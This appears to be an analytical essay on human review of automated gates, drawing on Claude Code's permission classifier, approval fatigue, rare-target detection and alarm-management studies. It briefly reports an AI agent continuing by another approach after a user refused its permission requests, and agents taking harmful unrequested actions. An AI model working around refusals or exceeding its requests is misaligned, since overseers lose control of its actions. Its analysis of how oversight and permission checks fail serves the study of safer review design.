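With this many testers, the sampling error is only about two percentage points in either direction, but the design raises bigger doubts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a command that wiped the test environment would destroy nothing they cared about. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what, so they may have concentrated on finishing the coding task. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product. It doesn't report how many harmless commands from the same sessions the classifier would have blocked, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

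A developer guarding her own files would probably do better than 13.6%. These differences alone seem unlikely to raise her to 97%, but we can't tell from the experiment where between the two she would fall.

### The fall from 17% to 5%

Anthropic also reports that testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the experiment compares testers who saw it early with others who saw it late. It therefore doesn't show directly that approval fatigue made any individual tester less careful.

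The comparison would be fair if the experimenters had picked the position at random and every session had been long enough to reach it. Anthropic doesn't explain how the position was chosen or how many testers were in each group. Suppose 60% of testers read their prompts and catch 25% of dangerous commands, but work too slowly to reach a fiftieth prompt. The other 40% click through quickly and catch 5% throughout. The average catch rate would then be 17% early in a session and 5% late, even though nobody's attention had declined.

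If the testers really did get worse, they may have been tired or habituated, meaning that they responded less and less to a repeated signal. Or they may have reasonably concluded, after 50 harmless prompts in a row, that the next would be harmless too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) connects approval fatigue with the psychological distinction between quick, automatic judgement and slow deliberation, and points out that users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, identifies pressure to deliver as another reason people keep approving.

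To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to short and long sessions and vary how many prompts were dangerous. Anthropic describes no such assignment. However, experimenters have long studied the effect of rarity by itself.

### People miss what they rarely find

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people become worse at finding a target when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of items that contain a target. The participants, who were not experts, looked for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects. The pictures resembled X-rays of luggage, and participants could look at each one for as long as they liked.

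Wolfe (2016), *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes a design with 2,000 pictures, 2% of which contain a tool, and a few hundred pictures, half of which contain one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives the lower prevalence as 1% and reports a four-fold increase in the miss rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that miss rates in several experiments with untrained people can reach 40% or more when prevalence is 10% or below.

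Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal screening workload at an urban hospital over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognizing an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, at 50% prevalence, they missed 12%.

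The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew the second session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real, so it is unlikely to explain why performance was worse there. In the later session, all six readers found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, so the images of those seven contained enough information for a trained reader to detect them. The radiologists also did better while reading 100 cases in one sitting, which shows that a large number of decisions doesn't ruin performance if many of the cases are positive.

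Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found the effect in another professional group. The effect may get worse as targets become even rarer. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, an analysis of millions of rounds of a phone game about airport security, reports that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

When targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before reporting one and give up the search sooner, according to the usual account summarized in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026). The stricter standard of evidence seems to be the main mechanism. As a result, people miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. The radiologists fit this pattern, with false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference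 was not statistically significant.

When needed records are rare, the reviewer tends to ask for more evidence before she objects. That would be sensible if both mistakes were equally bad, but in the cleanup job losing a needed record is 500 times as bad as keeping a useless one, so she should object on slight suspicion.

### How harmless records dilute the queue

The reviewer in the earlier example got 40 uncertain records a day, 8 of which should stay. Adding 200 records whose check timed out, only 1 in 500 of which would be wrong to delete, would lower the prevalence of wrong deletions in her queue from 20% to 3.5%. If the low-prevalence effect carries over to this kind of work, she will be more likely to approve deleting the original eight, even if she has time to read everything.

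Putting the timeouts in a separate queue would protect the original eight. This matters because a low hit rate does most of its harm when it affects the review of records that are likely to matter. Reviewers would probably miss a larger share of the wrong deletions in the new queue, but there would be very few of them. With the earlier costs, reviewing a timeout is better than keeping the record as long as the reviewer stops about 15% of the wrong deletions.

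An obvious countermeasure is to plant some wrong deletions so that they are less rare. Wolfe's laboratory tried a range of interventions, mostly with X-rays of luggage, and Wolfe reports that most failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists, among the failures, making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. A burst of practice with frequent targets and feedback on each answer did help people find more of the rare targets afterwards, but they also raised more false alarms.

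Airports project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. CREST's *What Improves People's Ability to Detect Rare Targets*, a summary from a security research centre, reports that short bursts of several such images, spaced further apart, work just as well. It cautions that the images may not look real enough to change how common screeners think threats are. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having a second person read every scan. For the cleanup job, planted records would need to look like ordinary unreadable ones, and the system would have to ensure that approving one never deleted anything.

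Some misses may have a simpler cause. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people who repeatedly press "absent" often respond too fast and notice their mistake a moment later. When they could correct their last answer, most of the increase in misses for rare targets disappeared. However, the increase persisted in searches of realistic luggage X-rays, even when people could correct their answers. A short undo window after each approval would be easy to add and would let reviewers reverse hasty approvals, but it can't help a reviewer who never noticed the problem.

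### When most alarms are false

A request for review is a kind of alarm, and how people respond to alarms depends partly on how often those alarms have been wrong. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge and pressing a key whenever its value left a safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Each student completed 80 scored rounds, half of which contained a failure on the gauge.

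One group had no help. The others heard a spoken alert from an automated aid, which came in three versions:

- a perfect aid, which announced all 40 failures and nothing else;
- an aid prone to false alarms, which announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms;
- an aid prone to misses, which gave no false alarms but announced only 8 of the 40 failures.

Dixon and colleagues told the students which kind of error to expect.

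The false alarms did more harm than the misses. Students with the alarm-prone aid took an average of 1.91 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.88 seconds for those whose aid missed most failures and 0.82 seconds for those with no aid. They were also worse than the students with no aid at telling failures from normal readings. They still reported 93% of the failures that the aid announced, so they weren't just ignoring the alarms. The delay suggests that they checked the gauge each time before answering, yet they accepted about a third of the false alarms as real.

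Dixon and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is leaving the gauge alone while the aid is silent. Misses reduced only reliance, as expected, but false alarms reduced both. Students whose aid gave false alarms but never missed a failure still kept checking the gauge while the aid was silent, and their tracking suffered. An employee who receives too many pointless review requests may similarly start to doubt the gate's ordinary decisions and spend time on records that it classified correctly.

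Both faulty aids were right in 60% of the rounds. Wickens and Dixon estimated in a 2007 synthesis of earlier studies that an aid is worse than no aid when its reliability falls below about 70%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* notes that people often keep depending on such an aid anyway. This threshold is easy to misapply to a gate, because the reviewer sees only the records the gate sends. Suppose the gate sends 240 of its 10,000 records to review, and 18 of those deletions would be wrong. If the gate is right about every record it doesn't send, its overall reliability is almost 98%. But more than nine out of ten of its requests concern a harmless deletion, whereas even the alarm-prone aid in the experiment was right in 40 of its 72 alarms.

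Each group had only seven or eight students, and a student could check an alarm within seconds. A scanned contract takes longer to check, so each false alarm wastes more of the reviewer's time and probably makes approving without looking more tempting.

### Six tasks, and most defects still got through

Review can fail for reasons other than long queues and rare problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment described the problem. In the last two, it passed the checks but had a silent defect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

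Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. They had only six pieces of work to review, and four were faulty, so neither a long queue nor a low rate of faulty work can explain the misses.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required check, but often it was poorly suited to finding the defect. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, wouldn't necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Across all the silent defects, participants produced evidence that could reveal the fault in 35 cases and recognized the fault in 30. They fixed 26 of those 30, and two more defects by other routes.

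Participants' confidence did not indicate how good their work was. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, but some of the extra time may have gone into the repair itself. Requiring reviewers to spend a minimum time on each item might therefore achieve less than these figures suggest.

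Participants who rated their programming knowledge higher also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Resolution rates varied even more between tasks, from 8% on one to 75% on another, so the overall average of 39% depends heavily on which defects the experimenters chose.

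The experiment also hints that vigilance fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Across all sequences, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

Participants improved more clearly between the two halves of the experiment, catching 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after they had seen the results of their first three solutions. They didn't check more often in the second half, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and so may suspicion. One participant who learned of an unexpected failure concluded that the tasks might contain a trap.

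Some evidence suggests that people can be useful supervisors when they have something to contribute. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites work in which collaboration with an agent improved performance for real users. Collaborating differs from approving commands because the person supplies preferences and expertise that the agent lacks. A reviewer who knows that a supplier's contract runs until next year can contribute in the same way.

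### Matching the remedy to the cause

A reviewer may miss a wrong deletion because she has too many items, because too few of them are real problems, or because she has too little information to judge the one in front of her. A remedy for one of these causes can be useless for the others. Splitting a queue of 240 records between two employees halves the work for each but doesn't change the share of wrong deletions. Planting known wrong deletions raises that share but gives reviewers more decisions to make. Neither remedy gives a reviewer more information about an item she can't read, such as an encrypted file.

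*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage that AI agents had done to files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, which the paper connects with the burden of answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. People who report damage are not a random sample of users, so the reports show that both problems occur in practice but not how common they are.

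One of the paper's examples is a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever is in the script, which the prompt doesn't show. Even a developer who saw only that prompt all day and gave it her full attention couldn't judge it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether an action can be reversed. A request to delete an unreadable record could also state why the gate couldn't read it, when someone last opened the file and whether a backup exists.

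The causes also correspond to different kinds of unreadable input. A classifier outage sends reviewers too many items, random timeouts send them records that are almost always harmless, and reviewers can't read encrypted or corrupted files any better than the gate can.

A company that doesn't know why its reviewers miss things could use the method that Evans and colleagues used on radiologists. It would mix wrong deletions that reviewers missed in normal work with harmless ones, in a short session where about half are wrong. If reviewers now catch the wrong deletions, the records contained enough information and the queue was the problem. If they still miss them, a shorter queue is unlikely to help.

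### Reviewers with something to lose

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes the field's controlled studies for relying mostly on artificial verification tasks and indirect measures. Professionals who care about the outcome might do much better, but this is an assumption. One of Dissanayake's participants shared it, saying that the tasks felt unimportant and that high stakes would have led them to check more.

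The radiologists are the best evidence against relying on this. They were specialists with 5 to 30 years of experience who believed they were reading scans of real patients, yet they missed 30% of the cancers. Incentives can help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that giving different rewards for different targets improved people's detection of the rare ones, but prevalence had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

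Working conditions also differ from those in the laboratory, in ways that could make review better or worse. An employee knows her own files, can ask a colleague and can put off a decision until she has the answer. But she also has deadlines, and may not learn for months that a record she approved for deletion was needed. None of these experiments followed a person through months of approving the same kind of request. They also tend to treat a refusal as final. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several permission requests, but the agent carried on with another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary.

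Inserting known cases into ordinary work avoids many of these problems, and Evans and colleagues propose it as a routine way to audit screening. They blocked official interpretation of the inserted cases, and only told radiologists that a case was a test when they tried to file an abnormal report. A company could do the same with records it knows it needs. With fifty planted records, a measured miss rate of 30% would be compatible with a true rate of about 18% to 44%, which is a rough estimate but enough to rule out a hit rate of 97%.

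## What records of working review queues show

A company that has never planted a test case in its queue still has a log of what its reviewers approved and rejected. Unlike the experiments, such logs cover months or years of real work, but they rarely show whether each decision was right.

### When users approve 97% of requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of these permission prompts. In August, Anthropic reported a figure of 97%. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

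The rate alone can't show that. In the symbols of the cost calculation, the share of prompts that users reject is

qh + (1 − q)f

where q is the share of prompts that are dangerous, h is the hit rate and f is the share of harmless requests that users turn down. Suppose that 1 prompt in 200 is dangerous and that users reject 3% of all prompts. A user who catches every dangerous command must then be rejecting 2.5% of the harmless ones as well. A user who catches none must be rejecting 3.0% of the harmless ones. Their logs would look almost identical, because nearly all the rejections concern commands that would have done no damage.

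Dangerous requests are probably rare. Anthropic tested its classifier on only 52 real cases of the agent overstepping its instructions, all from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. It says the set is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to capture and label the attempt.

The change from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Rejections fell from 7 in 100 to 3 in 100 within about five months. Growing inattention would explain this, but so would better models that propose fewer bad commands, or a change in who uses the product. Anthropic doesn't say what period either figure covers, or whether it counted prompts the same way both times.

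It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, 13 times the rate for single commands, so they don't simply approve whatever is put in front of them. The comparison isn't perfect, since a user may reject a plan just because she wants the work done differently, while few people care which command lists the files in a folder. But she must have read at least part of the plan to know that she disagreed with it.

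### Users who switch the prompts off

The clearest evidence comes from users' settings, because people who have turned off the prompts can't be reading them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for the shell, a standing permission for every command that fits a pattern. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command at all, and another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which gives the agent almost as much freedom. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent nearly unlimited permission, or only of those who had written a rule, in which case about half did.

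Anthropic also found that 62% of users had bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once. A more useful figure is the 25% of interactive sessions that start with the checks already bypassed.

This limits how much review can catch across the product. If dangerous commands are spread evenly over sessions, perfect reviewers in the other three quarters would catch only 75% of them. Reviewers as good as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who caught 13.6%, would catch about 10% of all dangerous commands.

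Bypassing the checks can be sensible, for example when a developer runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad command can't reach anything valuable. The settings data don't separate these users from people who were tired of clicking. Anthropic reports that one customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted the classifier because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. This is a customer story from a product announcement, but it describes a risk that the cost formulas left out. A company can choose default-to-review and end up with default-to-proceed because the people who are supposed to review turn the checks off.

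An employee who reviews deletions for the cleanup job may not have such a switch, but she can still approve all 200 at once if the software lets her.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at the harm that followed under each kind of check. In May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A language model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of the harm, where 0 was fully reversible, like overwriting a scratch file, and 7 was comparable to deleting rows from a live database. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

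Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under the classifier. Anthropic reports a gap in the same direction at every severity level it tested, and the result agrees with its experiment on paid testers.

The main reason for caution is how the sessions were selected. For example, there could be 10,000 sessions of each kind, with 24 cases of serious harm in each group. If the pipeline flags 1,000 classifier sessions, including all 24 cases, the rate among flagged sessions is 2.4%. If it flags only 381 manual sessions, again including all 24 cases, the rate is 6.3%, even though the two checks let through the same amount of harm. This could happen if, say, a command that the classifier blocks makes a session look suspicious, so the pipeline flags more harmless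 sessions. Anthropic doesn't describe what triggers a flag or how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

Users had also chosen their own mode, and those who had switched to the classifier by May might have been more experienced or worked on different projects. The grading model could have made mistakes, but these would create a gap only if they were more frequent for one mode. Classifier sessions tend to run longer without interruption, which probably makes the classifier look worse because the agent has more time to do damage. A comparison per hour of work might therefore have shown a wider gap.

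Records like these can establish how much harm followed each kind of check. To show that the check caused the difference, Anthropic would need two groups that would otherwise have had similar outcomes, and its own rollout came close to providing them. From 14 August, it planned to start new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans under the classifier unless the user had set a different default. For roughly another month, Enterprise customers would get the classifier only if they opted in. Anthropic could compare the change in serious harm on the first three plans with the change among Enterprise customers over the same weeks. Permanent differences between the two groups would cancel out, since each group is compared with its own past. The comparison would need a random sample of all sessions, not just flagged ones.

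### Doctors who override drug alerts

Hospitals have dealt with this problem for longer. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact badly with another, the prescribing software shows a warning, which she can accept or override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) systematically reviews these overrides, which many earlier studies had reported were common.

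Rates from single hospitals are close to those for coding agents. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The most common reason they gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27.1%). A doctor who does either has taken the warning seriously, even though the log counts it as overridden. She may instead have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest, and the log doesn't show which happened.

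*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 "very severe" alerts at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists then reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of those cases, and doctors accepted 79.2% of the recommendations.

These figures give a rough estimate of the share of real problems the doctors caught. They accepted about 4,500 alerts. If the overrides that pharmacists reviewed were typical, pharmacists would have made recommendations on about 1,080 of the 33,900 overrides. Counting every accepted alert as a real problem and every recommendation as a miss, doctors caught about 4,500 of 5,600 problems, or 81%. The first assumption may make this estimate too high and the second may make it too low, and the hospital may not have chosen typical overrides for review.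 Even so, an override rate of 88% is clearly compatible with doctors catching most real problems.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found a much higher acceptance rate in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals from 2009 to 2011, where many unimportant warnings had already been screened out. Doctors there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. The study then reviewed eight randomly chosen overrides from each of the 62 providers who overrode most often, and classed 338 of the 496 (68.2%) as appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

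The same calculation gives about 9,900 accepted alerts and 4,700 inappropriate overrides, for a hit rate of 68%. So the practices with the much lower override rate may have had the worse hit rate. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because a pharmacist's recommendation is a different test from a later judgement of appropriateness, and the Harvard sample came from the heaviest overriders. Still, the comparison shows that a company would learn little from setting its reviewers a rejection target. It would learn much more from having a second person check a random sample of approvals.

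### The same alert, thousands of times

In the teaching hospital's records, 49.8% of the very severe alerts were for one combination of blood thinners, an oral anticoagulant and a form of heparin. The software raised this warning about 19,000 times in three years. The study attributes false alerts to two faults in the software. It checked prescriptions over too long a period, so it could pair a drug the patient had stopped taking with one she had just started. It also did not account for facts about the individual patient, such as QTc, a heart rhythm measurement that shows whether certain drugs are risky for her.

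A doctor who has dismissed this warning many times has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. The danger is that some patient really will be on both drugs. Asking doctors to read more carefully would do little to reduce that risk, whereas a narrower screening interval could remove a large share of the warnings at once. Similarly, if one type of scan caused 100 of the day's 200 unreadable records in the cleanup job, those 100 should be handled with a single fault report.

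ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021) attributes the buildup of such warnings in refinery and power station control rooms to how easy alarms have become to add. Until the 1970s, every alarm took up space on a physical panel and needed its own engineering work, so somebody had to justify it. Modern software lets an engineer add an alarm with a click, much as one of Takáts's banks can send an extra report with almost no effort.

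### How many alarms an operator can handle

The process industries have responded with numerical limits. The two main sources are EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard whose international counterpart is IEC 62682. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines them into a set of benchmarks, including these for each operator or console:

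| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number of alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Below 1% | Above 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The limit on the average alarm rate is based on an estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the fault and see the plant respond before handling another. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* lists the workload levels from EEMUA's 1999 edition, in which two alarms in ten minutes are manageable and five are probably too many.

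The cleanup job's queue can be measured on this scale too. An eight-hour day has 48 ten-minute periods, so the reviewer's original 40 records come to 0.8 per period, just inside the target. With the 200 unreadable records added, she gets five per period. If the gate breaks and sends her all 10,000 records, she gets 208 per period.

A reviewer handling deletion requests needs only two minutes for each record and, unlike an operator responding to a refinery alarm, doesn't have to watch a plant recover. But 240 records at that rate still fill the entire eight hours, leaving no time for breaks or for records that take longer than usual.

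The trade magazine Chemical Engineering describes these limits as a reasonable starting point, based largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote them. ABB notes that EEMUA 191 contains no mandatory requirements. Many plants miss the targets. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports that about a third of the 37 operator consoles studied met EEMUA's recommended rate of less than one alarm in ten minutes during normal operation, and about another quarter had between one and two. According to Chemical Processing, the average was 2.3 alarms in ten minutes, while a study by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), found an average of five.

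When an operator's action is part of a plant's safety system, HSE's *Control systems* gives 1 in 10 as the typical assumed probability that the operator fails to take the correct action. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and regular monitoring of all three, 1 in 100 may be achievable, but nothing better. These figures correspond to hit rates of 0.9 and 0.99, the same as for the ordinary and the excellent reviewer in the cost calculation. Engineers use them as planning assumptions, and they aren't measurements of real operators. Only the higher rate exceeds the roughly 97% that review needed to beat keeping in the cleanup job.

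### The alarms at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales after staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* uses the accident as an example of what poor alarm systems can contribute to.

The regulator's case summary, HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists several other failures. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Staff had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and operators had no proper overview of the process on their screens. Too many alarms made their response less effective, and they tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

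The accident therefore can't show how much the alarms alone mattered. With fewer of them, operators might have had time to work out that the valve reading was false, or they might have believed it for longer because it looked valid. A list of legal holds that fails to load and looks empty creates the same difficulty, since review depends on the information on the screen being correct.

Milford Haven also shows why the timing of a queue matters more than its average length. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators need alarms mostly when something goes wrong, which is when most alarm systems fail. A queue for unreadable inputs is also longest during an outage, but the cleanup job can wait for an answer, whereas the refinery kept running, which was dangerous.

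### Secret records that wait for a reader

The US government has left classified records untouched for decades. Agencies must check them for continuing risks to national security before the National Archives can make them available. Releasing a secret is irreversible, so the government has a strong reason to keep a record closed until somebody has read it.

The difficulty is the number of readers. An article published by the American Historical Association (2023) puts the State Department's maximum capacity at eight million pages a year, or just over one terabyte of data. The presidential libraries hold far more than that:

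| Presidential library | Digital records | Years of State Department capacity, if it had to review everything |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | About 4 terabytes | About 4 |
| George W. Bush | 80 terabytes | Almost 80 |
| Obama | 250 terabytes | Almost 250 |

The last column is an upper limit, since many of these records don't need the department's review. But even if the department had to read only a tenth of the Obama records, that would take its entire capacity for about 25 years.

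Under Executive Order 13526, permanent classified records are automatically declassified after 25 years unless an agency claims an exemption, so on paper the default switches to declassification when nobody acts. This puts pressure on agencies to review records in time. The State Department's reviewers work through more than 100,000 diplomatic cables a year for this purpose, and the department expects to have to review more than 650,000 a year by 2030. Agencies still have to evaluate records before they become available, so researchers may wait much longer than 25 years.

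In 2023, the State Department began using a classifier for this work. Its staff reviewed a sample of cables from 1998 by hand, retrained the software on the results, and ran it on all 121,536 classified cables from that year. The software marked 72,891 as needing no exemption from the department and 1,427 as needing continued protection. It could not place the remaining 47,218, or 39%, in either group.

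Many of these undecided cables seem to be hard for people too. When the department examined similar cases from 1997, it found ambiguous content on which experts may disagree or need more information. The software also had trouble with cables containing other agencies' secrets, which the department has to refer to those agencies. So the cables left for human reviewers take more judgement than the average cable did. If the software still can't decide on 39% of cables when the workload reaches 650,000 a year, reviewers will have about 250,000 to read annually, more than twice as many as the department previously had to review in total.

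Reviewers also confirm the software's decisions. In tests on the 1997 cables, its decisions to declassify were correct 99.29% of the time. At the same rate, about 520 of the 72,891 cables from 1998 would contain something the department should protect. A reviewer would be looking for about one such cable in every 140, which is close to the conditions in which radiologists missed 30% of cancers. Decisions to withhold were correct only 81.43% of the time. The department designed the software to err toward withholding, and people check every decision that would delay public access.

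Jeffery Charlston, who wrote the article and heads the division that does the reviews, says the software has cut the department's labour on cables by more than 60%. He is describing his own programme, and cables are the easiest material because they have a consistent format and years of past decisions for the software to learn from. Email and its attachments will be harder. But the department was able to keep the cautious default and still shorten the queue because a closed record can wait for a better classifier.

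### What appeals leave out

Waiting for review is riskier for online platforms, because people can keep watching a harmful video until someone removes it. When YouTube sent its reviewers home in 2020, it relied more on automated removal, so more videos came down before a person had checked them. This approach is default-to-proceed for removals, with the appeals process as a kind of undo window. The platform can restore an election video after the vote, but it can't recover the views the video would have had in the week before.

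Reinstatements after appeal are an incomplete measure of the software's mistakes because they include only those that an uploader noticed and contested. A platform short of reviewers may also judge appeals less carefully. A platform that left doubtful videos up would have fewer removals to appeal, and would learn of videos it wrongly left up only through viewers' complaints, if at all. Comparing appeals would therefore almost automatically make it look better than a platform that removed doubtful videos.

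To find out which default did less harm, the platforms would have to draw random samples of removed and remaining videos and have people judge them without knowing what the software had decided. They would also need to know how many people had watched each harmful video, because one with a million views can do more harm than thousands that nobody saw.

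## The failure defaults that shipped systems use

Every shipped gate has a failure default, even if the team that built it never discussed one. Anthropic and OpenAI describe theirs in some detail, and their coding agents normally don't run an action they couldn't check. Defaults vary more in older infrastructure, mostly because stopping has very different consequences for a web shop, a mail server and a cluster of computers.

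### What Claude Code does without a verdict

The classifier that decides most permissions in Claude Code's auto mode is a language model on a remote server, so it can fail like any other online service. Anthropic explains that if the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code doesn't run the action and reports the cause when it can, such as an overload, a timeout or a lost connection. The agent sees this message and usually retries on its own. Claude Code also doesn't run the action if it can't parse the classifier's reply, and a second attempt usually succeeds.

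Sometimes a separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. Claude Code then denies the action but tells the agent that the classifier did not judge it unsafe. It also advises the agent to work on other tasks, because the same conversation would trigger the filter again. Before version 2.1.225, the agent received the same message as when the classifier blocked an action, so it could not tell that its command might be safe.

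In all these cases the default is to keep things as they are, and Claude Code doesn't ask the user. She sees a dim line under the command saying it did not run, and must press a key to read why. Claude Code also lists recent denials, and she can let the agent retry an action from that list. Anthropic notes that an action doesn't appear there if the classifier's answer didn't parse or the filter refused the request. A reviewer with limited attention needs such entries left out because they carry no judgement. But a user who comes back after an hour and checks only the list won't learn that the gate was failing.

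*Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, an outside reading of the program's code, also found that errors, timeouts and unparseable answers all lead to a block. It describes a quick first check followed by a slower one. If the first answer can't be parsed, the command goes to the slower check, and only a second failure blocks it. According to Anthropic's documentation, most failures lead to a plain denial, so the post overstates when it says that Claude Code asks the user to confirm manually if the check fails.

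### When the conversation is too long

The main exception is when a conversation is too long for the classifier, which needs the user's request and the agent's actions since then to judge a command. Claude Code tries to compact the conversation by replacing it with a summary. If it can't and a user is present, it shows an ordinary permission prompt.

Asking the user is reasonable here because trying again would fail, and she may be able to judge the command without rereading the whole session. But the prompt comes late in the session, when Anthropic's testers did worst. An auto mode user will have seen far fewer prompts by then than the testers had, so she might do better, or she might have stopped paying attention to the session.

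In newer versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's server can check actions as part of the agent's own request to the model. If the conversation is too long for that check, Claude Code denies the action and the user has to shorten the conversation. Claude Code can therefore respond to an overlong conversation with either a prompt or a denial, depending on where the check runs.

### When no user is present

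Developers also run Claude Code from scripts, with nobody there to answer a prompt. In May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Error reference*, such a run aborted if the conversation was too long for the classifier, because the conversation could only get longer. By November, Anthropic described a different default, in which the action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

Both versions fail closed for the command. The newer one keeps the rest of the work, but a run that finishes with one step missing may look like a success, so the failure is easier to overlook than an aborted run.

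Blocking a step can also make a later one dangerous. Suppose a nightly script has the agent back up a database and then delete the old copy. If the classifier can't check the backup command, that command doesn't run. But if the developer has written a rule that always allows the deletion, Claude Code may run it without sending it to the classifier. The agent is told that the backup failed and will probably stop, but the failure default doesn't force it to. A denial keeps things as they are only if the system also blocks the actions that depend on the denied one.

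For a few kinds of failure, Claude Code stops waiting for the agent to resolve the problem. For example, it ends an unattended run with an error after ten responses in a row without a verdict from the server.

One check fails open with a warning. When an agent hands part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent, the classifier reviews the subagent's work before the main agent reads its report. Anthropic says that if the classifier is unavailable for this review, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. Withholding the report would waste finished work, and because the classifier could already check the subagent's individual actions, the remaining risk is that the report misleads the main agent.

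### Making an unreadable command readable

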